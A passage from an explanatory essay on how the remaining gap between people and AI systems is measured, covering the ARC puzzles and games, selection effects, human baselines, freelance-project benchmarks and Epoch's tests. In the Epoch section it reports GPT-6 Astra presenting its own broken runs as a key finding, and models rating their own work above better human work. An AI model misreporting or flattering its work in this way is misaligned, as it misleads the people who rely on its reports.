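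Critics of Deep Blue could describe the shortcut it used and list what it couldn't do. It is much harder to defend the claim that translation never took intelligence simply because LLMs can do it. An LLM that translates a contract can also explain it, find a mistake in it and write a program to check the next one. Critics may still say that this is not intelligence, but they then have to name something the LLM lacks, not just point out that it is a machine.

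Making a test harder is not necessarily an example of the AI effect. The WMT organisers need difficult texts because easy ones no longer distinguish good systems from each other. For 2026, WMT considered testing whether systems could keep a writer's "yuhuuuuuu" in the right style, or translate a data file without breaking its format. Both are reasonable requirements for a translation system, but Bar-Hillel never said that machines would be unable to meet them, so a system's failure would not prove his argument about the pen right.

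Arguments of this kind are easier to settle when both sides write down the rules first. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. Neither man could tailor the rules to the machine's weaknesses, because nobody knew in 2002 what sort of machine would take the test.

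## How the remaining gap between people and machines is measured

A single pass-or-fail test, like the one in Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, can't measure how much better people still do than machines. Researchers have tried to measure this in two ways. Some collect short puzzles that almost anyone can solve but the best programs can't. Others give AI agents whole projects that a client once paid a professional to do, and have people judge the results. By late 2026, programs had caught up with people on the most famous puzzles but still failed more than half of the projects.

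### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In one, the first grid of every pair contains green outlines, and the second contains the same outlines with each enclosed area filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Chollet wrote a thousand puzzles by hand and kept 200 secret so that nobody could train a program on them. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only what he called core knowledge, such as knowing that objects hold together and can be counted.

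Programs scored below 20% until 2024, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That year the winner of a contest that limited computing power reached 55.5%. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, reached 87.5% with a very large amount of computing power.

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, released a second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Programs that tried huge numbers of rules could solve many of the old puzzles, so the designers left out puzzles that such a search could solve and wrote others that combine several rules or make one rule depend on the context. They tried the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public and kept those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's contest, describes the aim of every version as "easy for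 humans, hard for AI". The winning program scored 24%.

A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Contest entries run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open LLM each write and test a program that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Most of this method is general-purpose, but a network of only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, also scored 35.69%, so part of the test can evidently be solved with much less than a general model.

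### Games without instructions

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of games. Chollet (2026) introduced it in March and reported that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has some controls, but isn't told what the controls do or what counts as winning. Each level recombines things the player had to discover earlier. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public games and two private sets of 55.

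The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent needs a larger number *a*, it earns (*h*/*a*)² of the credit. With a baseline of 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 earns 25%, and one that takes 200 earns 1%. The agent earns nothing for levels it doesn't finish, and later levels count for more. A score of 1% could therefore mean that an agent finished every level with about ten times as many actions as the baseline, or that it finished hardly any levels.

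The early models mostly failed to understand the games. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff went through 160 replays together with the models' reasoning. One common failure was to notice correctly what an action did and then build a false picture of the whole game around it. Later models improved very quickly:

| Tested in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Company's own memory features |
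|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July figure comes from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the September figures from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures from Faisal.

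The two columns differ in the software that connects the model to the game. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other set-up also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI complained about the difference in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in one set-up and 98.0% in the other.

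ARC Prize defends the standard set-up because it treats every company's model alike and a future AGI should be able to cope with it. That is reasonable for comparing models with each other, but the other column seems fairer for comparing them with people, because the human players could remember their thoughts from earlier moves.

With its memory features on, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once leading models understood a game, they generally played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

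Astra cost much more than the human players, though. Human players received $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That comes to at most about $18 a game. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize did not conclude that Astra was an AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals.

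### Seeing without words

People see ARC's grids as pictures, while a program usually receives them as rows of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well systems do on ARC-AGI-3. If so, poor perception caused some of the failures that had looked like poor reasoning.

*BabyVision*, published in January 2026, tests visual perception more directly. It has 388 questions of 22 kinds that require almost no knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle or finding the shape that differs from the rest. Adults averaged 94.1%, while the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, below the level of six-year-old children. The designers suspected that models turn a picture into words too early. This would make the line puzzles hard, because few people could describe a tangle well enough for someone else to follow one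 of its lines.

Those scores are nearly a year old, and the newest models probably do much better. But Moravec's paradox still partly holds. In a November test by Ding and colleagues, people scored 20 points higher on spatial puzzles than GPT-6 Astra, a model that had outplayed the typical person at ARC-AGI-3.

### When a test keeps only the failures

ARC's designers look for tasks that people can do and programs can't, then look for new ones when programs catch up. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* filtered its puzzles for the same purpose. This is a good way to find programs' weaknesses, but it largely determines the size of the measured gap in advance.

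Imagine 100 kinds of task, on each of which people succeed 95% of the time. A model matches them on 80 kinds and succeeds 5% of the time on the other 20. If the model then masters ten of those 20, the results change as follows:

| Tasks in the test | People | Model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 kinds | 95% | 77% | 18 points |
| Only the 20 it fails | 95% | 5% | 90 points |
| All 100, after it masters ten more | 95% | 86% | 9 points |
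| The same 20, after it masters ten | 95% | 50% | 45 points |
| The ten it still fails and ten new ones | 95% | 5% | 90 points |

In the last row, the designers have replaced the ten tasks that the model mastered with ten others, outside the original 100, that it can't do. The reported gap is as large as ever, although the model can still do everything it could do before, plus ten more tasks. Someone who looked only at the selected tests would see no progress. Judging by how fast scores rose on one of those tests would exaggerate the progress, because halving the gap raised the score by 45 points on that test but by only nine over all 100 tasks.

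The human score on ARC-AGI-2 partly reflects how its puzzles were selected. The benchmark includes only puzzles that at least two people solved, so its human panel was bound to reach 100%.

Luck adds to the effect. If a model passes a kind of puzzle half the time and the designers keep only the puzzles it failed on a single attempt, the model starts at 0% on the test. On a second attempt it would score about 50% without having improved. Designers can avoid this by measuring each model several times, or by choosing tasks with one model and reporting the results of others.

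A test chosen because models fail it can still refute a sweeping claim. If most people can follow a line through a tangle and a model can't, the model can't do everything people can. To find out how common such tasks are, researchers would need to sample tasks without regard to whether models fail them, and they would have to decide what to sample from. Freelance projects are one option, but they leave out everyday tasks that people don't hire freelancers to do, such as picking a shirt out of a laundry basket.

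### Which people, and on what terms

In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles of the first ARC. On the harder half, the average participant got about 64% right. Yet for all but ten of the 800 puzzles, at least one participant found the answer. A program that scored 80% on the harder half would do much better than the average participant but still miss many puzzles that at least one person solved.

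ARC-AGI-2 has the same two baselines. The average person who took it scored about 60%, while the panel reached 100% because different people failed on different puzzles. Chen's 91.25% is about 31 points above the average person and nine points below the panel. Both comparisons are valid, but the panel is something like Yampolskiy's HumanBest, which combines everyone's abilities, and it may not include anyone who scored 100% alone.

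About 500 members of the public, not chosen for their skill at puzzles, supplied the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3. The baseline is the median number of actions among players who completed a level. Excluding people who gave up makes the human standard look higher. The pay probably made it look lower, because players earned $5 for completing a game however many actions they took, so they lost only time by pressing buttons to see what happened. If they had been offered a bonus for using fewer actions, they might have done so, and Astra's lead would have been smaller.

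The time allowed can even reverse the result. For *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk and colleagues at METR gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning research problems. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents of 2024 worked quickly but gained little from extra time.

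### Freelance projects and office work

Task selection can also make the gap look too small. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models specifically for these benchmarks. Most paid work is not easy to grade, and developers have no test version of it to train their models on.

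Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to try to measure such work. It contains 240 freelance projects in areas including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In one, described by Import AI (2026), the client wants an existing engagement ring re-created. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work, which human evaluators compare with the paid professional's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good, as the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains.

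The best agent scored 2.5% at the launch. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% puts it less than 58.7 points behind a human freelancer, because a second freelancer compared with the first would not score 100%. The first one's work would sometimes be better. If the two were equally good and the evaluators called a fifth of the pairs equal, the second would score 60%, which is the 20% that were equal plus half of the remaining 80%. However, the index leaves out projects that require talking with the client or working in a team, and those may well be harder for agents.

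In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of these requirements on average, but Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

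Some of the mistakes were serious. In one trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one.

Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This is an example of the selection effect, since the task was dropped once the model had mastered it. Including it would have raised the average only slightly, from 65% across eleven tasks to 68% across twelve if the model scored 100% on it, but would have changed the headline from "none of the tasks" to "one of them".

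In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including two newer ones. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but again no model met the staff standard on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so whether AI could do that task depended on whether Epoch compared it with its staff or with a contractor.

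A model can average 82% and still produce no acceptable work if acceptable work must meet every requirement. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it meets all 20 about 36% of the time. With an 82% chance, it does so about 2% of the time. The pattern is similar on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects that would take a person weeks and involve thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5 met more of the requirements than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

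Epoch's result is harder to reconcile with the 41.3% on freelance projects. If Fable 5.2 had that chance of success on each of 11 independent tasks, it would fail all of them only about 0.3% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The explanation is probably both that research work is harder for models than the average freelance project and that Epoch's staff are harder to please than the index's evaluators.

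### Work that a program can check

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offered a more general explanation in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones.

There is good reason to expect this, because models can practise far more cheaply on tasks that a program can mark, such as those in Deeptune's copies of office software. The evidence mostly fits. Models have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, with Lean checking the proofs, while Hong and colleagues found them better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. In Epoch's November test, models rated their own work above better work by people, so a developer can't simply have the model judge the work.

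However, a task may be called "open-ended" because it requires a new idea or because it lacks a clear standard of success. The fast method for 3-SAT required a new idea, which Claude found, but a proof checker could confirm that the method worked. Epoch's chart required no new idea, but nobody can write a program that determines whether a chart is cluttered. The results so far suggest that the lack of a clear standard holds models back more than the need for a new idea.

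A clear standard is not always enough for machines to match people. A computer can check instantly whether a sofa has got round a corner, but people are still better at getting it there. Epoch's tasks and the AA-Briefcase projects are also long and full of scattered information, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from their being open-ended. The task that Epoch dropped, making a basic chart, is short but leaves some room for judgement. Fable 5.1 could do it, which is slight evidence that length accounts for some of the difficulty in the other tasks.

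The word "growing" is the weakest part of the claim. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that no program can mark, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which a program marks, rose faster, from 1% to 100% on selected games. But the two scales have little in common, so these rises don't show whether the gap between the two abilities has widened.

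Open-ended work is also hard to measure because people disagree about its quality. In GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work, experts chose the better of two pieces without knowing who had made them. They agreed only about 70% of the time, according to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors. If one piece is always better and each expert independently picks it with probability *q*, they agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which equals 0.7 when *q* is about 0.82. A model whose work was worse every time would still win about 18% of the comparisons. The evaluators of the Remote Labor Index can't have made this kind of mistake often, or the first agents would have scored far more than 2.5%.

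ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027. According to Faisal, the new test will require systems to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. The designers will need a way to grade ideas they did not think of themselves. In mathematics a proof checker can do that, but in most other subjects they would have to turn each idea into something a program can test, or pay people to judge it.
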